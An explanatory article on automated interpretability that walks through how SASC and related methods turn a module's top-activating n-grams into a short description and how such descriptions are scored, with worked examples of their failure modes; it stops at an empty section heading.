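# Describing what a neural-network module responds to from its top-activating text

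## What a text module is and what its strongest responses show

A neural network consists of many small parts, each of which turns its input into numbers. To find out what one part responds to, a researcher can run a large body of text through the network, pick out the passages that produce that part's highest numbers, and look for what they have in common. The answer is a short phrase such as "food preparation". People used to find the common theme themselves, but in 2023 researchers began using language models to do this. *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method, SASC (Summarize and Score). Much of the vocabulary below comes from that paper, and it fits the other methods too.

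### One text in, one number out

A *text module* is any function that takes a text and returns one number, called the module's *activation*, or response, for that text. The output of a single neuron and the probability that a language model gives to one particular token can both serve as text modules. The function does not have to be inside a neural network.

A neuron does not quite meet the definition, because it produces a value at every token rather than one value for the whole text. Tokens are the words or pieces of words into which a language model splits text. A text of eight tokens therefore gives eight values, which need to be combined into one, usually by averaging. The table shows the result for an invented neuron that responds to food, with each word counted as one token.

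| Text | Value at each token | Average |
|---|---|---|
| she sliced the cucumber | 0.1, 2.3, 0.4, 3.2 | 1.5 |
| the lawyer who called on Tuesday likes cucumber | 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 0.6, 3.2 | 0.5 |
| he parked the car | 0.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 |

"Cucumber" produces a value of 3.2 in both of the first two texts, but the longer text's average is a third of the shorter one's because it includes six words with values near zero. Ranking the texts by their highest single value would have tied them. Averaging favours text that stays on a topic over text that only touches on it, though a three-word text has few words that could lower its average.

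Singh and colleagues treat the module as a *black box*. They feed text in and read the number that comes out, without using the network's weights or internal structure. They lose some information this way, but the same procedure works on very different objects, including a statistical model of a patch of brain.

The input texts are *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive words. "She sliced the cucumber" contains two trigrams, "she sliced the" and "sliced the cucumber". The n-grams come from a *corpus*, a fixed collection of text, and those that produce the module's largest responses are its *top-activating text*. Other methods use whole sentences or passages instead of n-grams. Corpora differ in size and subject. WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, holds about 9.2 million distinct trigrams, while a set of spoken stories from The Moth, a storytelling programme, holds about 140,000. Subject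 matters because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a corpus without mathematics is unlikely to lead to a description about mathematics, even if the module responds to it.

### Neurons, dictionary features and voxels

Three kinds of module recur in this literature. The most obvious is the single neuron, since engineers build the network out of neurons. But many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so no short phrase describes them well.

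One suspected cause is *superposition*. A layer with 500 neurons might need to represent several thousand distinct properties of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the hypothesis that a network represents each property as a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular mixture of neurons, rather than with its own neuron. Several thousand directions cannot all be at right angles in a space of 500 dimensions, so they interfere with one another. The interference is tolerable only if few of the properties are present at once.

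If this is right, the directions make better modules than the neurons do. *Dictionary learning* is a way to search for them. It takes a large number of activation vectors x (the lists of values that a layer produces, one list per token) and looks for a fixed set of directions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, such that every x is close to a weighted sum

x ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

in which most of the weights c are zero. Each direction is a *dictionary feature*, and its weight c for a given token is its activation there. Cunningham and colleagues find the directions with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network with one hidden layer. Its training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights. The penalty is what drives most weights to zero.

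The features that SASC later described came from an earlier paper, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), by Yun, Chen and colleagues. They first looked at the individual dimensions of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, and found no clear meaning in them. They then learned one dictionary for all of BERT's layers together and called its entries *transformer factors*. At the bottom layer, the top-activating words for factor 30 are all "left", in various senses, including left hands and left halfbacks. By layer 4 only the verb remains, as in "the soul as it left the body". A simple classifier given only this factor's activation can tell the verb from the other uses about as well as a version of BERT trained specifically for the task. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, is 96.5 per cent, compared with 96.3 for BERT.

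Singh and colleagues turn a factor into a text module by choosing a layer of BERT, averaging that layer's vectors over the tokens of the text, and solving for the factor's weight. With 1,500 factors and 13 layers, counting the input layer, this gives 19,500 modules.

The last kind of module comes from neuroscience. A *voxel* is a small cube of brain tissue, 2.6 millimetres on a side in the data that Singh and colleagues used, and a scanner measures its activity as one number that changes over time. An *encoding model* is a fitted function that predicts this number from what the person is hearing, reading or watching. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) describes the standard practice, in which the researcher fits a separate regression for each voxel and then checks its predictions on recordings not used in the fitting. In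 a simple case from *Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations*, nineteen English speakers listened to Moth stories, a program converted each word to a list of 300 numbers, and the model expressed each voxel's response as a weighted sum of those numbers.

Singh and colleagues do the same with richer features, taken from a 30-billion-parameter language model, and with about 20 hours of stories for each of three people. They need the fitted function because nobody could present all the n-grams to a living listener. The scanner took one image every two seconds, so the 140,000 trigrams of the Moth stories alone would take about 78 hours at one per image. A function can process them quickly, but the resulting description applies first to the function, and a phrase that fits the function may not fit the tissue. For the 1,500 voxels they chose, the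 predicted and measured responses had an average correlation of 0.35, which is good for this kind of data but still far from 1.

### Why start at the top, and what follows from it

The practice of looking at the strongest responses came to language from computer vision, where researchers had long collected the images that activate a unit most. They look at the strongest responses partly because a typical neuron or feature is inactive on most text, so its activations on a random sample of passages would be mainly zeros. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in their lecture notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that a language model described neurons better when it saw strongly activating examples than when it saw random ones.

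*Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2016) explicitly assumes that high activation indicates importance. This is reasonable, but it could be wrong for a given module, since later parts of a network may use moderate values as well as extreme ones.

A description therefore supports only a narrow claim about a module. If SASC returns "food preparation", this means that text about food preparation elicits the module's largest responses, as far as anyone can tell from the corpus. Singh and colleagues state that their method does not cover the module's full behaviour. The summary is based on the 50 trigrams with the highest responses, about one in 185,000 of the trigrams in WikiText. It gives no information about text that produces a middling response or pushes the activation far below its average.

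A module's moderate activations can come from different kinds of text than its strongest ones. Cunningham and colleagues list one dictionary feature with the description "the number '5'" and a note that personal names and some nouns activate it at low to moderate levels. Someone who saw only its highest activations might miss the names. They also examined the single dimension of the same model that best represents apostrophes, and found that it carries different information at different levels of activation.

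A description can fit a feature's strongest activations and still be too broad. For example, one feature responds mainly to apostrophes, and its strongest activations are almost all on apostrophes. But it stays inactive on many apostrophes, because other features respond to those in "we'll" and "don't". The description "apostrophes" therefore doesn't reliably predict when the feature will be active.

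A description of a neuron's top-activating text is easily mistaken for a broader claim about the neuron. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separates two such claims. The first is that the neuron activates on all the inputs that fit the description and on no others. The second is that the neuron plays a causal part in how the model handles the concept. Either might be true of a particular neuron, but a list of top-activating text cannot establish it.

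### Methods before 2023

Kádár and colleagues interpreted the units of their network, Imaginet, by hand. Imaginet learned from image captions, with one half predicting the next word of the caption and the other predicting the features of the picture. The researchers passed every caption in a test set through the network, stored each unit's value at each word, and read the word sequences that gave each unit its highest values. One unit in the picture half had "cords and cables" and "and a laptop" among its top trigrams, and they labeled its theme home electronics. A unit in the word-predicting half responded to a vehicle followed by a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving". A reader can spot a pattern like that, which combines grammar and meaning, without having thought of it beforehand, but someone has to read the top sequences for every unit.

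Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, automated the interpretation of top-activating sentences in networks that translate or classify text. They averaged each unit's activation over the positions in a sentence, took the sentences with the highest averages, and used a parser to break them into all their constituent phrases, words and word parts. They tested each fragment as a candidate description of the unit by repeating it to the length of an average sentence ("the ball the ball the ball …") and feeding the result to the network. They kept the three fragments that produced the largest responses in the unit. For one unit, these were "legal", "law" and "legislative".

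They also compared a unit's mean response to sentences containing its fragments with its mean response to sentences without them, and divided the difference by the unit's whole range. SASC's score has much the same form. The procedure cannot generalise, because every candidate is a string that occurs in the sentences. The reader has to infer "law in general" from "legal, law, legislative", and a unit whose sentences share a subject but no vocabulary will get three unhelpful fragments.

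Searching a corpus has its own weakness, because a corpus contains only what people happened to write. If a neuron responds to both food words and sports words, and the two rarely occur together, the top of the list may show only one of them. If every sentence in the corpus is grammatical, the neuron may appear to respond to grammar when it does not. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried to avoid this problem by building the input from scratch with gradient ascent, which adjusts the input a little at a time in whatever direction raises the activation. Because a word can't be adjusted slightly, they started with a blend of all the words in the vocabulary at each position and gradually sharpened the blend until one word dominated.

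On Imaginet, gradient search produced higher activations than the best corpus n-grams. For one neuron, the corpus search found "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.4, while the gradient search reached 64.5 with an ungrammatical five-word string that included "calzone", "raspberries" and "pizzas". Another neuron seemed from the corpus to respond to horse racing, but the constructed text also included motorbikes. These results show that a corpus list can be incomplete. However, the method needs the network's gradients, so it does not work on a black box, and a person still has to interpret its jumbled output. Few followed it up, and *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) counts only one other earlier attempt on language. When Singh and colleagues later tested the method against known answers, it did badly.

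The first system to write free descriptions of individual neurons worked on images. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most, marks the regions responsible, and writes a caption for what the regions share. Among possible captions d for a set of regions E, it looks for the one that maximises

log p(d | E) − log p(d)

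where p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron at all. The second term penalises captions that are safe but empty. (In practice the system gives that term a reduced weight, because at full weight the captions come out as broken English.) Both probabilities had to come from data, so the team paid people to describe the images for about 20,000 neurons, three people to each neuron, or 60,000 descriptions in all. Even so, the system described a neuron for dog faces and cupcakes without mentioning the cupcakes.

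### What a language model added

A general-purpose language model removed the need for those 60,000 descriptions because it already has a wide vocabulary for describing what things have in common. It can also name a theme that none of the examples contains. In Singh and colleagues' work, the top n-grams for one voxel model included "sliced cucumber", "cut the apples" and "sauteed shiitake", and the language model answered "food preparation". A method that picks out fragments would have been little help here, because the phrases share no content words.

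A language model can also describe more modules than any group of readers could. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which was concurrent with SASC, used GPT-4 to describe neurons from their activations, and OpenAI released the descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. The cost has since dropped. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with around $200,000 using earlier methods.

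Descriptions became more numerous but not better, and OpenAI itself judged GPT-4's worse than those people wrote. A language model is also more likely than a person to invent a common theme, because it will normally supply one when it has to complete a sentence about what thirty unrelated phrases share, whereas a person may give up. Singh and colleagues therefore treat each description as a candidate, which they accept only after testing the module on newly written text.

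## How SASC turns top n-grams into one phrase

SASC uses a second language model, the *helper model*, to write its candidate descriptions. The helper model receives a short list of n-grams that produced high activations and returns a phrase. It has no access to the module itself. Singh and colleagues separated this step from scoring to keep each of the helper model's tasks simple, which they expected to reduce the risk of invented answers.

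### From the corpus to five candidates

The procedure for one module has six steps:

1. Extract every distinct n-gram from the corpus. The default length is three words.
2. Run each n-gram through the module on its own and record the activation.
3. Sort the n-grams by activation and keep the top 50.
4. Draw 30 of these 50 at random.
5. Insert the 30 n-grams into a prompt and give it to the helper model.
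6. Collect five candidate descriptions.

SASC then scores the five candidates on newly written text and returns the one with the highest score.

The prompt begins "Here is a list of phrases:", followed by the 30 n-grams and the question "What is a common theme among these phrases?" The last line starts an answer, "The common theme among these phrases is", and leaves a blank. The original experiments used text-davinci-003 as the helper model. This version of GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so it fills in the blank. A script then tidies the result, for example by converting it to lower case and removing extra spaces. The script probably also cuts the text at the first full stop, because one published description reads "end with a closing punctuation mark (e.g" and breaks off there.

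The random draw in step 4 is meant to keep the helper model from relying too heavily on the highest n-grams. Suppose the five highest trigrams all contain the same surname. A prompt made from the top 30 would include all five, or one phrase in six. In a random draw of 30 from the top 50, each has a 60 per cent chance of inclusion, so on average three would appear, or one phrase in ten.

Singh and colleagues do not specify whether the five candidates were all generated from one draw of n-grams or each from a separate draw. Two separate draws would share 18 n-grams on average, so the candidates would differ partly because they summarise different lists. If all five used the same draw, they would differ only because a language model can complete the same prompt in several ways.

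Step 2 takes most of the computing time, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of distinct n-grams. Running a module over WikiText, which Singh and colleagues used for BERT, takes about 66 times as long as running it over the Moth stories, which they used for the voxels. Longer n-grams also require more runs, because fewer of them repeat. WikiText has 157,000 distinct single words and 3.7 million distinct pairs, and going from pairs to trigrams multiplies the number of runs by about 2.5.

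A researcher can reduce the computation by running only a sample of the n-grams. Modules in the same network can also share computation, because one run of BERT on a trigram produces the vectors for every layer, which determine the activations of all 19,500 modules. The helper model adds little computation to this step, since each prompt contains only 30 short phrases.

SASC's official implementation is a single function in the Python package *imodelsx*. The user supplies a list of texts, a function that returns one number per text, and the n-gram length. SASC needs only text from the helper model, not token probabilities, so the current release works with any model that can generate text, including recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

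### Three lists from the brain data

Singh and colleagues print three of the n-grams behind each of several voxel descriptions. For the voxel described as "food preparation", these are "sliced cucumber", "cut the apples" and "sauteed shiitake". (The stated setting is trigrams, and the paper does not explain why two of these have only two words.) To describe all three, the helper model needs a category that covers slicing, cutting and frying, and another that covers a vegetable, a fruit and a mushroom. "Cutting" would leave out the shiitake, and the apples are not vegetables. "Food" would fit all three n-grams but would leave out that someone is preparing it.

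The description "relationships and loss" is less successful. The n-grams printed for it are "girlfriend now ex", "lost my husband" and "was a miscarriage", which are all about losing someone close. The description is wider than that, since it could also cover a happy wedding or a lost wallet. "Losing a partner or a pregnancy" would have been closer. The n-grams that Singh and colleagues did not print may justify the wider wording, but a reader who has only the description cannot tell whether "and" means both subjects together or either one.

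The difference also affects the next step, because the helper model writes its test texts from the description alone. If it treats "relationships and loss" as two subjects, it may write about weddings. If the module responds only to bereavement, the description will then score poorly even though it was nearly right.

The helper model gave another voxel the description "counting or measuring time", based on "count down and", "weeks became months" and "three more seconds". It stretched the description to include "weeks became months", which is about time passing rather than counting or measuring it.

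### What the summary leaves out

The prompt lists the n-grams without showing how strongly each one activates the module. Suppose a module responds strongly to 12 trigrams about chess and barely to anything else. SASC still takes the top 50, including 38 that have little to do with the module. On average, only about seven of the 30 phrases in the prompt would be about chess. The helper model could disregard the other 23 if it had the activations, but without them it has to find something that chess and arbitrary phrases have in common.

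A module that responds to tens of thousands of trigrams also causes trouble, because the top 50 are a small and possibly odd selection from them. SASC keeps 50 trigrams whatever the size of the corpus, which is one in 2,800 from the Moth stories but only one in 185,000 from WikiText. A larger corpus covers more subjects, but its top 50 are also more extreme.

SASC runs each distinct n-gram through the module once and ranks it without regard to how often it appears in the corpus, so the list doesn't show what usually activates the module in ordinary text. The list can also contain overlapping trigrams, because SASC removes only exact repeats. A sentence with one strongly activating word can contribute three trigrams that contain it, so the 50 trigrams may come from far fewer than 50 sentences.

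A module that averages over tokens returns one number for "sliced the cucumber", which doesn't show whether "sliced" or "cucumber" produced the response. If the module responds to vegetables and fruit whether or not they are being prepared, "cut the apples" may still be near the top of the list, but "food preparation" would be the wrong explanation. The helper model has to infer which words were responsible from what the n-grams have in common.

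SASC runs each trigram through the module without any surrounding text, so neither the module nor the helper model has the context to distinguish between different uses of the same words. In a story, "was a miscarriage" is probably about a pregnancy, but in a report of a trial, the next words could be "of justice". Running the trigram alone does ensure that no earlier sentence contributed to the activation. However, it also means that SASC never tests the module on the kind of text it normally processes. BERT was built to process passages, and many of its units may behave differently on three words cut from the middle of a sentence, such as "count down and".

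The prompt contains only n-grams that the module responds to. The helper model gets no near-misses, which are n-grams that look similar but leave the module inactive, and these would often be the most informative examples. If the module is inactive on "bought a cucumber" and "ate the apples", then food alone is not enough and preparation matters. If it responds to them just as strongly, "food" is the better description. SASC computes activations for any such trigrams in the corpus in step 2, but discards them when it keeps the top 50. Other methods give the helper model whole passages with an activation for each token, so it can compare words that activate the module with words that do not.

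A polysemantic module may respond to both cooking and football. If its football activations are slightly lower than its cooking activations, football may not reach the top 50 n-grams. If both themes reach the top 50, the random draw will rarely remove either. A theme with only five of the 50 n-grams has a better than 99 per cent chance of appearing in the prompt, and contributes three n-grams on average. The problem is that the helper model then has to fit both themes into one phrase.

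If the phrases have two themes, the helper model can drop the smaller one and answer "cooking", or choose a word broad enough for both, such as "activities", which also covers painting and chess. Sometimes it names both, as SASC's description "air and sequencing" for BERT seems to do. Another description for BERT begins "many of them contain the word seymour", so some of the phrases evidently didn't contain that word. SASC doesn't go back to those phrases to check whether they share another theme.

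### Narrow, middling and broad phrases

Even a list with one clear theme does not determine how broad the description should be. The table gives four phrases that would fit the printed cucumber n-grams. The last column has an invented example of text that fits that row's phrase but not the one above it.

| Possible description | Further text that it covers |
|---|---|
| preparing fruit, vegetables and mushrooms | peeled the carrots |
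| food preparation | kneaded the dough |
| food | ordered a pizza |
| everyday life at home | folded the laundry |

All four fit the list equally well. They differ in what they predict for text outside it, and the prompt contains no such text, so the breadth of the description depends on how the helper model tends to word things. Here it chose a phrase of medium breadth, as most people probably would. That makes the description sound natural, but it isn't evidence about how the module responds to dough.

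The descriptions of one BERT transformer factor show how much the wording can vary. Singh and colleagues treat the same factor at different layers as separate modules, each with its own list of n-grams. For factor 378, SASC returned:

| Layer | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 | names of sports teams |
| 1, 2, 3 and 5 | professional sports teams |
| 4 | professional sports teams in the united states |
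| 6 and 7 | sports teams |
| 8 | sports teams or sports in some way |
| 10 | locations |

Some of this variation may be real, since deeper layers of BERT combine more information and the factor could respond to a wider range of text there. But the restriction to the United States appears at layer 4 and not at layers 3 or 5, which is easier to explain by chance in the sampling of n-grams or the wording of the phrase than by a change in the network. "Locations" at layer 10 could describe a new response, or it could be a different summary of a similar list of n-grams, since the names of American teams usually begin with a place.

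Some of SASC's descriptions are so broad that they exclude almost nothing. It described one factor as "people, places, or things", and another as "different aspects of life, such as activities, people, places, and objects". A third was "two or more words", which is true of every bigram and trigram in the corpus. MILAN, the image-captioning system, used a formula that penalised captions suitable for any neuron. SASC's prompt has no equivalent, so a very broad phrase remains a candidate until the scoring step.

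### A prompt that assumes one theme

The wording of the prompt makes very broad phrases more likely. The question presupposes "a common theme", and the last line already contains the words "The common theme among these phrases is". If the 30 phrases have nothing in common, the easiest way to complete that sentence truthfully is with something that covers nearly everything, such as "people, places, or things".

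Singh and colleagues do not report what the helper model outputs when given 30 trigrams drawn at random from the corpus, which would be an easy control to run. If random lists also produced phrases like "history in some way", which SASC returned for one factor, such a phrase would be little evidence that a module responds to anything in particular. A modern chat model might output that the trigrams have no common theme, but the prompt does not encourage that answer, and SASC has no way to return it as a result.

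The word "theme" may also lead the helper model to describe subject matter rather than grammar. Yun and colleagues had labelled one factor at layer 10 as the possessive apostrophe-s. SASC described it as "something specific, such as a ticket, tenure, film, song", followed by nine more nouns. These look like nouns that would follow an apostrophe-s, as in "the band's song". If so, the pattern was in the n-grams, but the helper model listed the things possessed and left out the apostrophe-s.

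Something similar may have happened with another factor, described as "traditional culture, with references to traditional territories, communities, forms, themes, breakfast, and texts". The simplest explanation for the odd inclusion of breakfast is that the n-grams all contained the word "traditional", and the helper model mistook the shared word for a shared topic. Yun and colleagues had labelled this factor "African names", so SASC may also have missed something else the factor responds to.

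The helper model does not always do this. Other descriptions are entirely about form, including "end in oss or osses" and "end with a quotation mark". A shared ending is apparently easy to detect when it is the only thing 30 short phrases have in common.

### Limits that the authors state

The first limitation Singh and colleagues list is that SASC assumes a short phrase can describe the module. This assumption fails for modules that compute something complicated or respond to an incoherent set of inputs. SASC still returns a phrase for these modules, and nobody knows in advance which ones they are. If the helper model is not good enough at summarising or writing text, Singh and colleagues recommend treating its output as candidates for a person to check.

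The corpus sets another limit, and it can mislead as well as omit. The documentation for *imodelsx* demonstrates SASC on a toy module that returns the number of characters in a string. The corpus has eight entries:

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| hippopotamus | 12 |
| rhinoceros | 10 |
| elephant | 8 |
| blue | 4 |
| red | 3 |
| x | 1 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 |

The three longest strings are all animals, so a helper model that received only those three would very likely answer "animals", even though the module responds to length. Long strings tend to be animals in this corpus, so the ranking cannot separate the two properties. Adding "responsibility" and "ant" to the corpus would separate them, because "responsibility" would rank first and "ant" would rank below "blue".

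Real corpora contain subtler coincidences of the same kind, as well as traces of how they were prepared. WikiText, for example, replaces rare words with a marker for unknown words, and one of SASC's descriptions for BERT is about phrases that contain this marker. The description may be accurate, but it is little help in understanding how BERT handles normal English.

The choice of corpus changes most of the list of top n-grams. Singh and colleagues give trigram counts for each corpus and for the two combined, which imply that only about 34,000 of the 140,000 Moth trigrams also occur in WikiText. The other three-quarters could never appear in a list made from WikiText, and they include the personal, spoken phrases that seem to matter for the voxels. When Singh and colleagues tested artificial modules, a corpus on the wrong subject reduced accuracy considerably, while changing the n-gram length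 mattered less.

Using n-grams limits what SASC can find, even with a perfect corpus. SASC feeds each n-gram to the module on its own, so the n-gram's first word is always at the start of the input. A neuron that responds to the beginning of a document will respond to every n-gram, and one that becomes active only after a hundred words will respond to none. Differences between the n-grams don't reflect position in either case, so the helper model can't identify position as what the neuron responds to.

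For the same reason, SASC cannot identify patterns that extend over a sentence or more. Yun and colleagues labelled one BERT factor at layer 10 a "repetitive structure detector" after reading its top words in context. A repeated structure does not fit in three words, and SASC described the factor as "versions or translations". It described another factor, which they had labelled "transition sentence", as "a comma". The human labels may also be wrong, but SASC could not have produced them.

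Singh and colleagues add that SASC fails to capture low-level patterns in text. Their results suggest that this is too strong, since they include descriptions like "end in oss or osses", unless those descriptions are mistaken. There is a narrower claim in the documentation for Microsoft's *automated-brain-explanations*, a repository with code for SASC and several later studies. According to the documentation, SASC is worse at patterns that depend on word order than OpenAI's method, which predicts an activation for each token, but it is simpler and faster, and works better for meanings when data are limited, as with voxels. Singh and colleagues suggest choosing the n-grams differently, so that the description covers more than the strongest responses, and giving the helper model information beyond n-grams.

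## How descriptions are scored and which errors each score misses

SASC chooses among its five candidate phrases by testing each one on newly written text. Other methods test a description on passages from a corpus. Either way, the score has to detect two opposite errors. A description may cover text that doesn't activate the module, or leave out text that does. Most scores in use detect one of these errors far better than the other.

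### The explanation score

SASC gives the helper model two prompts for each candidate. One begins "Generate 10 phrases that are similar to the concept of", followed by the candidate, and the other asks for ten phrases that are not similar to it. (Singh and colleagues describe the results as sentences, although the prompts ask for phrases.) SASC runs all 20 texts through the module and computes

explanation score = E[f(Text⁺) − f(Text⁻)], in units of σ_f

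where f is the module, Text⁺ is the text written to fit the candidate, Text⁻ is the text written not to fit it, and E stands for the average. σ_f is the standard deviation of the module's responses to the corpus. If the fitting text produces an average response of 2.0, the other text produces 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.75, the score is 1.5 / 0.75 = 2. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score, together with that score. Testing five candidates takes only 100 runs of the module, which is almost nothing compared with the millions of trigrams in the previous step.

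The text that does not fit the candidate description affects the score as much as the text that does. Singh and colleagues warn that this text should be neutral and omit the subject, and that the score may be biased if the helper model writes it badly. A request for phrases unlike "dogs" could produce "a house without any dogs", which lowers the score because it contains the word that activates the module. A request for phrases unlike "happiness" could produce ten phrases about grief. If grief pushes the module's response one standard deviation below its usual level, the score rises by 1, although the description is no better.

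Singh and colleagues suggest taking neutral texts from a generic corpus instead. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, do the equivalent for neurons in image models. They generate images from the description, subtract the neuron's mean response to ordinary photographs from its mean response to the generated images, and divide by the standard deviation of its responses to the photographs. They checked the method on the output neurons of image classifiers, where the correct label is known. For the ResNet18 classifier, correct labels scored 6.46 on average and randomly chosen labels scored −0.11. This kind of score can therefore separate a correct description from a completely wrong one, but separating it from a nearly correct one is harder.

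### A module that responds to dogs

Suppose a module responds at 3 standard deviations to any text about dogs and at 0 to everything else. The table gives the explanation score of several descriptions, assuming that none of the unrelated text mentions dogs. These scores are calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments.

| Description | Fitting test phrases that mention dogs | Explanation score |
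|---|---|---|
| dogs | 10 of 10 | 3.0 |
| beagles | 10 of 10 | 3.0 |
| animals | 4 of 10 | 1.2 |

"Animals" scores 1.2 because six of its ten phrases are about cats, horses and other animals that don't activate the module. The score therefore penalises descriptions that are too broad, but it usually doesn't penalise ones that are too narrow. "Beagles" scores as well as "dogs" because every phrase about beagles is also about dogs. Omitting poodles and terriers could lower the score only if they appeared in the unrelated text, and a model asked for phrases unlike "beagles" is more likely to write about something remote, such as tax returns.

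A description that misses a second theme can score as well as the correct one, as can a description that is too narrow. If the module also responds to trains at 3 standard deviations, "dogs" still scores 3, and the correct description "dogs or trains" scores no higher. The correct description could score lower if the helper model writes some phrases that combine the two subjects awkwardly or are about travel in general.

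The score can also favour a description that is too narrow. Suppose the module responds at 4 standard deviations to beagles and at 2 to all other dogs. The description "beagles" then scores 4, while "dogs" scores only a little over 2 because most of the phrases written for it will be about other breeds. If both are candidates, SASC returns "beagles". This is consistent with SASC's stated purpose of describing what produces the strongest response.

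### How large is a large score?

Scores of different modules are only partly comparable, even though they are measured in standard deviations. If a module returns 1 on half of all texts and 0 on the rest, its standard deviation is 0.5, so no description can score more than 2. If a module returns 1 on only one text in 10,000, its standard deviation is 0.01, and a description that is right for just one of its ten test phrases already scores 10. A score of 2 would be perfect for the first module and very poor for the second. This matters for dictionary features, which are inactive on most text by design.

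The length of the test texts also affects the score. The standard deviation comes from the corpus, presumably from responses to its trigrams, while the test texts may be full sentences. Responses are averaged over tokens, so a single activating word counts for less in a longer text. A correct description will therefore score lower for a module that responds to single words than for one that responds to a topic running through the whole sentence.

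Because the score is a difference between averages, a single test phrase can produce most of it. If nine of the ten fitting phrases produce an ordinary response and one produces a response 20 standard deviations higher, the score is 2. Kopf and colleagues also report the AUC, which is less sensitive to such outliers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen picture made from the description activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control picture does. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In the example above, the AUC would be only 0.55.

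### The best of five tries

SASC uses the same 20 texts to select a candidate and to report its score, so the reported score is too high on average. With only ten texts on each side, each candidate's score is partly luck, and the highest-scoring candidate is likely to have been lucky.

The best of the five candidates will score roughly 0.5 on average even if none of them has anything to do with the module and each has a true score of 0. If the module's responses to individual test texts have a standard deviation of 1σ_f, the difference between two averages of ten texts has a standard error of √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.45. The highest of five independent scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value, which is about 0.5 here.

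When Singh and colleagues counted the topics of their BERT descriptions, they excluded those scoring below 1 because they were less likely to be correct. Under the same assumptions, a single worthless description has about a 1.3 per cent chance of scoring at least 1, while the best of five has about a 6 per cent chance. Among 1,000 modules with no correct candidate, about 60 would pass with five candidates each, compared with 13 with one. The real figure could be higher, because ten phrases from one prompt tend to resemble each other and so carry less information than ten independent ones.

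Choosing the highest-scoring of five candidates biases the winner's score upward. This can be corrected by having the helper model write 20 new texts for the winner and reporting the score on those, which takes only two more prompts per module. The correction also matters when comparing SASC's phrase with one from another source, such as a human reader, because the human phrase is tested only once, without this selection.

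### Precision and recall

Statistics has standard measures for the two kinds of error, precision and recall. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applies them to neurons and counts an input as activating if the neuron's activation is above zero. For a given set of inputs,

precision = (inputs that fit the description and activate the neuron) / (inputs that fit the description)

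recall = (inputs that fit the description and activate the neuron) / (inputs that activate the neuron)

A description that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow or misses a theme has low recall. For the dog module, "animals" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.4 if two in five texts about animals mention dogs. "Beagles" has a precision of 1, but its recall is 0.05 if only one dog text in 20 is about beagles. The *F1 score* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is close to 1 only when both are. "Beagles" has an F1 score of about 0.1.

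SASC's test measures something close to precision, because the helper model uses the description to write all the text that fits it. Measuring recall requires collecting text that activates the module and checking how much of it fits the description. SASC could do this with its top 50 n-grams by asking the helper model which of them fit the chosen phrase, but it doesn't. Even that check would miss a second theme that is absent from the top 50.

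### Simulation scores

OpenAI introduced a different test in May 2023. A language model, called the simulator, receives the description and some passages and predicts how strongly the neuron activates at each token. The *simulation score* is the Pearson correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a,

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

where i runs over the tokens and a bar marks an average. A value of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means that there is no linear relation between them.

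This test can in principle detect both kinds of error, because the passages come from real text and the neuron may activate on parts of them that the description does not cover. In practice, the result depends on which passages are chosen. Simulation takes a lot of compute, since the model has to make a prediction for every token, so OpenAI computed the score on only ten passages per neuron. Five contained the neuron's top activations, since random text rarely activates it, and five were random.

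*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* shows why such a sample rarely exposes a description that is too broad. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its description is "years 2000 and 2001". If half of the inputs that fit this description contain "2001", its precision is 0.5. But the five top passages all contain "2000", so the simulator predicts those correctly. The error can only show up if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If 0.1 per cent of the passages in the corpus contain it, the probability of this is

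1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5 per cent. In the other 99.5 per cent of cases the wrong description can get a perfect score. Adding a few more random passages would not help much, because it takes about 700 of them to have an even chance of including "2001" once. Text written from the description solves the problem directly, since a model asked for examples of "years 2000 and 2001" will write about both. When the same paper measured precision and recall for descriptions with high simulation scores, both were far from perfect.

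The problem is worse when the text that the description wrongly covers shares a word with the text that activates the module. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and the description is just "the word stop". As EleutherAI points out, a simulator could mark "stop" as active in every context and still get a high correlation. The top passages all contain "stop" after "don't" or "won't", so marking every "stop" produces few errors.

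A simulation score also applies only to the kind of text it was computed on. OpenAI cautions that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on text unlike the training text, because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

### Asking only whether a passage activates the module

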